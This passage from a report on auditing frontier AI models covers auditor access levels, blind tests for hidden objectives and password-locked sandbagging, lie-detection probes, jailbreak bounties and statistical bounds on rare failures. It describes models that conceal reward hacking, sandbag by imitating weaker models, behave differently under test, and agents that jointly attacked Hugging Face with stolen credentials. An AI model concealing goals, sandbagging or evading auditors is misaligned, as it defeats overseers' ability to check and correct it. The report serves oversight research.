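| Versions without safeguards | Test the model and its filters separately | Whether the model is below a capability threshold; how much each safeguard contributes | That the versions differ only in their safeguards |
| Visible reasoning | Read what the model wrote before answering, including signs of cheating | How often the model deceives or cheats; whether a low test score is genuine | That the reasoning is complete and unedited |
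| Fine-tuning | Train the model on a few examples to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show | Capability thresholds; whether safeguards survive retraining | That no more capable model exists inside the company |
| Weights and internal activity | Calculate attacks instead of guessing them; look for internal signs of lying | Whether safeguards resist determined attackers; whether the model hides something | How the model came to behave as it does |
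| Training data, code and staff | Trace a behaviour to its cause; compare written rules with practice | Whether the company followed its procedures | That the files are complete and the staff candid |

A deployed chatbot usually combines a model with filters that screen requests and answers. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, an outsider can't tell whether the model is unable to explain it or a safeguard blocked the answer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test "helpful-only" versions, which lack safeguards and so show how much harm the model could do if those safeguards failed.

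Auditors need to be more cautious with a model's visible reasoning. Casper and colleagues point out that language models often explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they made them. A model's written reasoning may have the same flaw, so an auditor learns more from finding a suspicious passage than from finding none.

An auditor may also get a later level of access without an earlier one. The METR and Redwood investigators read more than a thousand internal transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the investigators could not query the main model involved. They could study what the agents had done but couldn't test whether that model would do it again.

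### Whether black-box testing is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone cannot support a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets an auditor calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the probability of a harmful answer. She can follow the gradients towards an input that breaks the model's safeguards. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, but researchers have found workarounds. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. An auditor who can fine-tune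 the model can also find out what it would otherwise refuse to say, because retraining it on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training.

Internal activity could in principle also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to flatter conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, she can only collect examples. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics. But a classifier may also fail because it is poor, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

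An auditor can get some of these benefits without access to the model's internals by computing an attack on a model with public weights and then trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now old models, were developed this way.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because outputs are direct evidence about the specific system being audited, testing them works regardless of the system's internal design, and this access carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

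The access an auditor needs depends on the claim she is checking. If a developer promises that fewer than 2 percent of answers to a published set of questions about self-harm will be unacceptable, she can send the questions, grade the answers and count. She would learn little more from the weights, because the promise concerns only outputs. If the promise is about real users' conversations, she needs the company's logs, which access to the model doesn't provide. Black-box testing can refute a claim that a safeguard resists attack, since one working attack is enough, but failing to find one doesn't confirm the claim. Similarly, a high score refutes a claim that a model is below a capability threshold, but a low score doesn't confirm it.

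Goyal and colleagues compared the benefits of more queries and internal access using small artificial classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions. In one task, an automated auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Sending more queries reduced the auditor's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points.

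The second task was to detect a developer that cheats by answering a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. When the auditor saw only the yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 however many queries it sent. Access to the classifier's raw scores and internal layers as well raised this to roughly 0.7 on average. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so these figures won't carry over to a frontier model. But an auditor of a frontier model could fail for the same reason, because a plausible answer contains no sign of which input produced it.

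### Blind tests of auditing methods

A more realistic way to compare levels of access is to hide something in a model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model during training. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what to look for.

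*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only a programming interface failed. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team had the weaker access, and its failure could reflect its skill or luck. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. Marks's method, which Sheshadri and colleagues later adapted, included training a model on documents that describe the behaviour. A team that could search those documents could have found the answer much more directly than one studying the model's internal activity.

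People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools to examine the model's internal activity. The agent solved Marks's game in 13 percent of attempts and tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

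In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models, combining 14 hidden behaviours with four training methods. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
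|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI model sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes many openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| The agent uses one of these three methods without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The agent alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

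The three best tools need only black-box access, but with more control than ordinary chat products give. Those products don't let users write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, so an auditor should ask for both abilities.

The white-box tools did worse. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. Two of them, including one that breaks internal activity down into recognisable concepts, helped little on any type of model. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and trained more strongly not to confess, nine of the twelve added tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

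Access to a model's internals may still be useful despite these results, because the agent often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue raw text, it never did. In another case, a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A better investigator might have followed the clue. The agent also couldn't search the training data, as a successful team in Marks's experiment could.

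The success rates also overstate how well every tool would work in a real audit. All 56 models contained something hidden, and one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and would have to rule out the wrong guesses.

Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test, which would undermine any claim that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent models with harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to identify the two sandbaggers.

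The auditors classified only one of five models correctly after 160 person-hours with access to the models' outputs and internal activity but no permission to train them. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Coin tosses would classify at most one model correctly about 19 percent of the time, so the first result is compatible with guessing.

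Black-box methods failed mainly because the sandbaggers, models that deliberately underperform, had learned to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. The auditors did better with probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagger, but models' harmless habits also set off false alarms.

Fine-tuning was much better at restoring sandbaggers' performance than at detecting them. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to an auditor checking a capability threshold, who needs to know the highest score the model can reach, whatever the reason for the earlier low one. The training example does have to come from the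 test being audited, because examples from other tests didn't work. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without having been trained to.

**Lie detection.** Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four openly available language models that had been told to lie. On the same scale as before, a probe given only the models' replies and probabilities scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 examples. A probe also given a single internal layer scored 0.92 with just 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers made almost no difference, except on one of the four models. Probes do, however, have trouble with lies that weren't in their training data.

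With full access and all the examples, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. On lies that models told under pressure from a user with harmful intentions, some probes did no better than guessing. More training examples often made this worse, perhaps because the probes were partly detecting the instruction to lie. An auditor buying a probe with a high score therefore needs to ask which kinds of lies it was tested on.

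### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to resist deep access. It could help someone steal the weights or let a competitor learn from expensive training methods. Even access through a programming interface carries some risk, since researchers have used it to extract training data and to copy one model's abilities into another. Companies also have less respectable reasons. Casper and colleagues note that an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and so create legal liability. They also report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always verify a system's performance better than direct access to source code.

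Several arrangements reduce the risk of leaks without shutting auditors out:

- **Secure sites.** Auditors work at the company's premises, on its devices, under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Remote tools.** An interface runs the auditor's white-box methods on the company's servers and returns only the results, so the weights never leave.
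- **Staged access.** The auditor develops her tests on a mock model and mock data that she can inspect fully, and the company then runs them on the real ones.
- **Restricted teams.** Only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, and they stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Each arrangement has a drawback. A company that hosts an audit may be able to watch the tests and prepare for them next time, so Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also keep the company from observing or influencing the work. They describe one system that protects both sides, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small models outside real use. Remote tools can expose the model's weights, because some combinations of internal results would let an auditor reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process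 for settling disputes over particular requests. Restricted teams make it harder for any one auditor to see how the parts fit together.

Developers already trust many employees with these secrets and regularly recruit from one another, which also weakens the objection that an auditor might leak them. An auditor bound by professional rules and legal penalties may be no greater a risk, though such rules barely exist yet for AI.

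Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals could bargain by offering the auditor more queries or computing power instead. That trade would be reasonable for measuring a gap between groups, but bad for detecting manipulated answers, where extra queries were useless without deeper access. Access to one internal layer might be enough for lie detection.

### Four levels of assurance

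Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels combine access with time, independence and how much an auditor has to assume. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access and duration | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; programming interface, visible reasoning, filters on and off, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
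| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule for this model | The sampled material is typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and relevant internal communications | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million a year |
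| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | The company obeyed agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | No evasion method exists that the designers haven't thought of | Several million a year |

Level 1 was the highest level that audits had reached when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Even the few outside evaluators with more than public access usually tested one system at one point in time and seldom examined how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach level 1. They admit that some other professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

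Levels 3 and 4 need tools and institutions that don't yet exist in usable form. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, which is still technically difficult. Level 4 also depends on hardware and cryptographic proofs. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors, a body to oversee them, and payment from someone other than the company. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

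The levels mainly differ in how well an auditor can rule out deception by the company. More access may not solve the separate problem of deception by the model. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to use model internals to investigate sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues' auditors had that access and wrongly flagged every model that wasn't sandbagging. A level 2 report that finds no sandbagging should therefore include the method's detection and false alarm rates on models where the answer is known.

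### The developers' own account

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. Its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes three purposes for third-party assessments.

The first is to confirm the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether the evidence supports its conclusion, or check whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for example, may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. The Forum acknowledges that a rerun may need a nearly identical model and full documentation, which are often hard to provide. It also says that assessors who review only documents learn how safeguards should work, but much less about how they do work.

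Assessors can also test a safety claim with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. This comes closest to what Casper and colleagues want, though the Forum doesn't say assessors should see the weights. Finally, they can supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. That may improve safety, but it is closer to contract work than to an audit, because the assessors help with the company's testing instead of checking its claims.

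Brundage and colleagues would let auditors examine the whole company and draw adverse conclusions when it withholds material without good reason. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on where they expect useful results, and the assessments complement internal work without replacing it. This suits a company that wants to find faults before a release, but it is less suitable for checking a promise, because the company being checked also decides how closely anyone looks. The Forum's report excludes broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance, so it offers no standard for the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

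## How much a sample of tests can rule out

Even an auditor with full access to a model can't try every input, so she tests a sample and infers from it how the model behaves on the rest. If the failure she is looking for is rare, the sample may contain no examples of it, and she then has to work out how common it could still be.

### The bound for a clean test

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its conversations, and the auditor tests n of them, picked at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

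(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives **p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

When the number of tests, n, is at least 100, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the bound to an invented chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
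| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 100 |

The actual failure rate may be much lower than the bound, and a model that passes 3,000 tests may never fail at all. But the auditor can't rule out 100,000 failures a day, because a model that fails that often would still pass all 3,000 tests about once in twenty attempts. One way of making the White House accord's hacking clause precise was to set a limit of one intrusion per 100,000 sessions. To check that limit, she would need about 300,000 sessions without an intrusion.

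An auditor who requires zero failures can also reject a good model. Suppose a developer promises a failure rate below one in 1,000, and the true rate is one in 10,000. In 3,000 tests, the model would still fail at least once about 26 percent of the time. With one failure in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so running 4,750 tests and allowing one failure gives the same assurance as running 3,000 and allowing none. The auditor would then wrongly withhold a pass only 8 percent of the time. She has to set the number of tests and the number of allowed failures in advance, because a developer that can keep adding tests until the result looks good will pass more often than it should.

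### How the assumptions fail for language models

The formula assumes that test inputs are drawn at random from the operational distribution (the mix of inputs in real use), that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that the grader is reliable. Tests of language models often violate all four assumptions.

Researchers write most safety tests themselves. If a model answers 3,000 invented prompts without a failure, that puts an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its failure rate for further invented prompts of the same kind, but no bound on its failure rate for what users type. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative about settings other than the ones tested. The failure rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than the test suggests, and is probably lower if the invented prompts are harder than what users type.

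Developers also change their systems while auditors are collecting data. If an auditor gathers 3 million clean conversations over three months and the company replaces the model halfway through, she has only 1.5 million from the current version. The bound for that version is two in a million, not one. (A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes a worse problem, since no number of tests would fix it.)

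A grader that misses failures also raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 tests with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above 0.2 percent. False alarms become a practical problem in very large samples. A grader that wrongly fails one acceptable answer in 1,000 would flag about 3,000 of 3 million acceptable answers, and people would have to read all of those before the auditor could report that the run had no failures.

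### Related prompts and the effective sample

The assumption that the tests are independent is the easiest to break by accident. Test writers often think of a few situations and then write many versions of each, changing names or wording. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well, so each extra version adds less information than a new situation would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

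**effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of variations, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if every prompt in a family always gets the same result. Take 3,000 clean prompts made up of 100 families of 30:

| Correlation within a family | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
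| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same. She could estimate it from an older model that fails more often on the same prompts, though the new model may fail in different patterns. It is more cautious to count each family as a single test.

Running the same tasks several times shows how consistently a model performs on them but adds little information about tasks that aren't in the set. METR, for example, runs each model about eight times on each of its tasks, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Agents that communicate are even less independent than repeated runs. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident shared a message board, so treating them as 1,200 separate trials would greatly overstate the evidence about how often such an attack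 happens.

### Sampling where the risk is

An auditor can learn more from a limited number of tests by focusing on conversations that are more likely to go wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on dangerous chemistry. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about three of these. She could instead split the traffic into two strata, chemistry conversations and all others, and draw 3,000 from each. If all the sampled chemistry conversations are clean, she can bound the failure rate among chemistry conversations at 0.1 percent. Because they make up a thousandth of the traffic, chemistry failures then occur in at most one in a million of all conversations. A plain random sample would need 3 million tests to support that bound.

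This approach is weak in the other 99.9 percent of traffic, where 3,000 clean tests are still consistent with 100,000 failures a day. Stratifying saves work only if the auditor has good reason to believe that failures are very rare outside the risky group. For some claims she does. A session in which the model has no tools or network connection can't end in a break-in, so she can leave those sessions out of a test for hacking. Conversations about dangerous chemistry are harder to separate out, because a program has to sort conversations by topic and will miss some that use unusual wording. She would need to measure how many it misses before relying on it.

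Oversampling also means that the auditor has to weight the results by each group's share of real traffic:

overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of traffic × failure rate in the group)

If 30 of the 3,000 chemistry conversations failed and none of the others did, the raw failure rate would be 0.5 percent. The weighted estimate would be the chemistry weight of 0.001 times the 1 percent chemistry failure rate, or one in 100,000, which is 500 times lower. Outsiders can't make this conversion for OpenAI's tests on distressed users, because they don't know the weights.

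### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test with no failures may still show how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today could get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They use these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

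The method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words or by generating many answers and counting.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
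5. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

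Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A developer could predict this rise even if its test produced no harmful answers.

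To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small subsets to predict results for sets of up to several hundred thousand prompts. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

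| Quantity forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

An average error by a factor of 50 is large, although most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed under two percentage points. The errors also varied widely. Forecasts of the worst prompt came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, so the rest must have missed by far more. The method did better when it used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, and came within a factor of ten in 86 percent of cases. It underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34 percent of the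 time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out all other wordings that give the same information. In a more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and searched them for a telltale keyword. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5. But 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts is 100,000 answers, so an auditor without access to the model's probabilities saves much less work than the number of prompts suggests.

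For an audit, the method's main drawback is that its forecast has no margin of error, so an auditor can't use it to claim 95 percent confidence that the rate is below some limit. The line depends on only ten prompts, and a different sample could noticeably change its slope. Jones and colleagues never tested a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the sample. They also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested Anthropic's models, which are now old, so an independent test on a current model would be valuable.

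Their results do show how small risks add up. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 percent, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once enough people use the model. It proposes borrowing methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers have long had to simulate rare events.

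Several papers from 2026 develop such methods. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which means drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 10,000 times more likely to come from the altered model than from the real one, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the real model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low, and will jump when such a failure turns up. The auditor may not notice the problem, because she will have seen plenty of other kinds of failure.

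Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using an altered model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method pauses the real model partway through its answers, drops some that seem unlikely to end in a failure, continues several copies of those that seem to be heading towards one, and adjusts the weights to compensate. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks. The method uses the model's internal activity to judge which answers are heading towards a failure, so an auditor would need white-box access or a developer willing to run it for her.

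*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one answer in 100 reaches a first warning level, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those is a failure, the failure rate is one in a million, but each step is common enough to measure. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The score still works when a method estimates exactly zero, which would count as infinitely wrong on an ordinary logarithmic scale. Such scores would help an auditor choose between methods, but she would still need to know which prompts people send.

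### Users who search for a failure

All of these methods concern how often failures occur when inputs come from a stable source. They suit average-case claims, such as a promise that few distressed users will get a bad answer. But a promise that a safeguard will withstand persistent misuse is a worst-case claim, because it has to hold against someone looking for the input that breaks it.

Suppose one prompt in a billion defeats a safeguard. A random sample of 3 million prompts has about a 0.3 percent chance of including such a prompt, so the auditor would almost certainly report a failure rate below one in a million. That rate would be correct for ordinary users but not for attackers, who don't choose prompts at random.

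Evidence for a worst-case claim therefore has to come from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to cause failures. Red-teaming effort is most naturally measured in hours. If testers find new weaknesses at a steady rate, the same arithmetic applies, and 3,000 hours without a discovery give an upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours. That bound covers only testers with similar skill, access and tools. If 100,000 such people each spent an hour on the product after release, up to 100 discoveries would still be consistent with the test result.

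Anthropic has run something close to this experiment. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 to outsiders who could defeat prototype filters with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and one found a universal jailbreak. The filters had changed, so the two trials aren't strictly comparable. Still, finding none in the first trial was compatible with up to four discoveries in 3,700 hours, so the later success didn't contradict it.

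A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret than a count of testing hours. It suggests that no participant had a method they were willing to sell at that price. It is weak evidence about people who never took part, including criminals who could make more money by keeping a method secret. The evidence is stronger if the organisers publish how many people tried, for how long, with what experience and under what restrictions.

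Jones and colleagues point out that an automated search optimising for failures can find ones too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of input. An auditor who has red-teamed a safeguard can report, for example, that 40 specialists spent 2,000 hours and found no method that worked on most of the test questions, but this doesn't prove that no such method exists. A developer that wants to be able to prove it kept its promise would do better to commit to a certain amount of testing before each release, or to fixing reported weaknesses within a set number of days.

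### Long agent tasks

A test of a chatbot's answer may take a few seconds, so auditors can run thousands. An AI agent may work for hours or days on one task, and each task needs a realistic environment, computing time and someone to examine what happened, so auditors run fewer tests on agents.

METR's time-horizon measurements have this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) relied on first timing human experts on the tasks. Most of the tasks took them eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that METR has to build longer ones as models improve. Timing one expert on each of 3,000 forty-hour tasks would take 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work.

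*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that mattered for the models it discusses, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's score. Such a small set is even less informative about safety. If an agent completed 14 different tasks without breaking a rule, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 19 percent. Running each task eight times would give 112 runs and an apparent bound of 2.6 percent, but that calculation wrongly treats repeats of the same task as independent.

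The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. The models hadn't changed, but METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Testing a chatbot on prompts that don't match real use creates the same problem.

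Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended work that calls for judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

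Both changes make the tests more relevant but the measurements less certain. An estimate of how long a task would take is weaker evidence than a timed attempt. A program can't score a research idea the way it scores working code, so people have to do the grading, which further limits the number of tasks. Even METR, which specialises in this work, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may force it to skip some new models.

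A safety audit could avoid part of this cost, because checking whether an agent breaks into a computer doesn't require timing a human expert. But it would still need long runs, because the risk in a long session may be much higher than in a short one. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 sessions of 50 actions each without an intrusion. If every action counts as an independent trial, the upper bound is six intrusions per 100,000 actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 5,000 actions per session would commit an intrusion in about a quarter of its sessions. Even this assumes that the 5,000th action is no riskier than the first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had first accumulated shared tools and stolen credentials, which they would not have had time to do in short, separate tests.

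Test tasks differ from real work in other ways too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences. Its original tasks could be scored automatically, rarely penalised mistakes and never involved other agents. An auditor relying on similar tasks could not have seen agents organise an attack together.

### Sampling from a complete file

Auditors of automated decision systems seldom face these difficulties. A benefits agency has a file of every decision its program made, so a random sample from the file matches real use. Errors are also often common. Michigan's reviewers overturned 93 percent of the fraud findings in their first batch of more than 22,000 cases. A random sample of 100 would have put the figure between about 88 and 98 percent, which is enough to show that the program was failing.

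A developer's logs of real conversations could give an auditor of a frontier model much the same advantage. For example, a court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. If a reliable grader went through all of them and found no instance of some failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate would be about one in 7 million conversations. But the sample spans roughly two years, so the bound would describe the average over many versions of ChatGPT, not the current one.

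For such a sample to work, the auditor has to draw it herself, or at least control the random selection, from a log that includes every kind of user the claim covers. Deleted chats and business customers whose data the company never stores leave gaps, so she should limit her conclusion to the traffic that remains. The failure also has to be visible in the log. An intrusion leaves traces in a record of an agent's actions, but she can't tell from a conversation whether someone followed bad medical advice.

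Measurements on real work can differ greatly from test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 23 percent of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October. Success rates varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that split its work evenly between those two would succeed 52 percent of the time. If monitoring made up four fifths of its work, the rate would be 68 percent, without any improvement in the agent.

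In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology commentator Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that the tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time are 33 times longer on METR's scale than on OpenAI's real work, and 41 times longer than on Google's. The comparison is rough because he extrapolates the METR figures from a different index. He also notes that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer and that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, which could explain much of the gap. The remaining difference is still a good reason to check claims about real work against samples of real work.

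A developer can replay prompts from past traffic to a new model before release, since the old responses don't directly show how the new model will behave. This works well for single questions. In a long conversation, the user's second message was a response to the old model's first answer, so the replay becomes less realistic with every turn. An agent may take a different action at the first step and end up in a situation the log doesn't cover. For agents, an auditor may have to start with a limited release and sample sessions as they happen, so some of the failures she counts will already have affected real people.

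## Whether the tested model is the one people use

An auditor can sample correctly and grade every answer well but still test a system that nobody uses. A deployed chatbot or agent is a model plus the instructions, tools and filters around it. The company may have given the auditor a different combination from the one it deploys, or may change the deployed combination after the audit.

### Honest tests of the wrong system

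This can happen without any intent to deceive.

| What differs | How the test result can mislead |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint, a saved version of the weights from one point in training | Later training may change a behaviour before release |
| The system prompt, hidden instructions that precede every conversation | One added sentence can make a model more cautious or more compliant |
| The tools | A model without network access can't break into anything |
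| The safeguards | Filters can block answers that the model itself would give |
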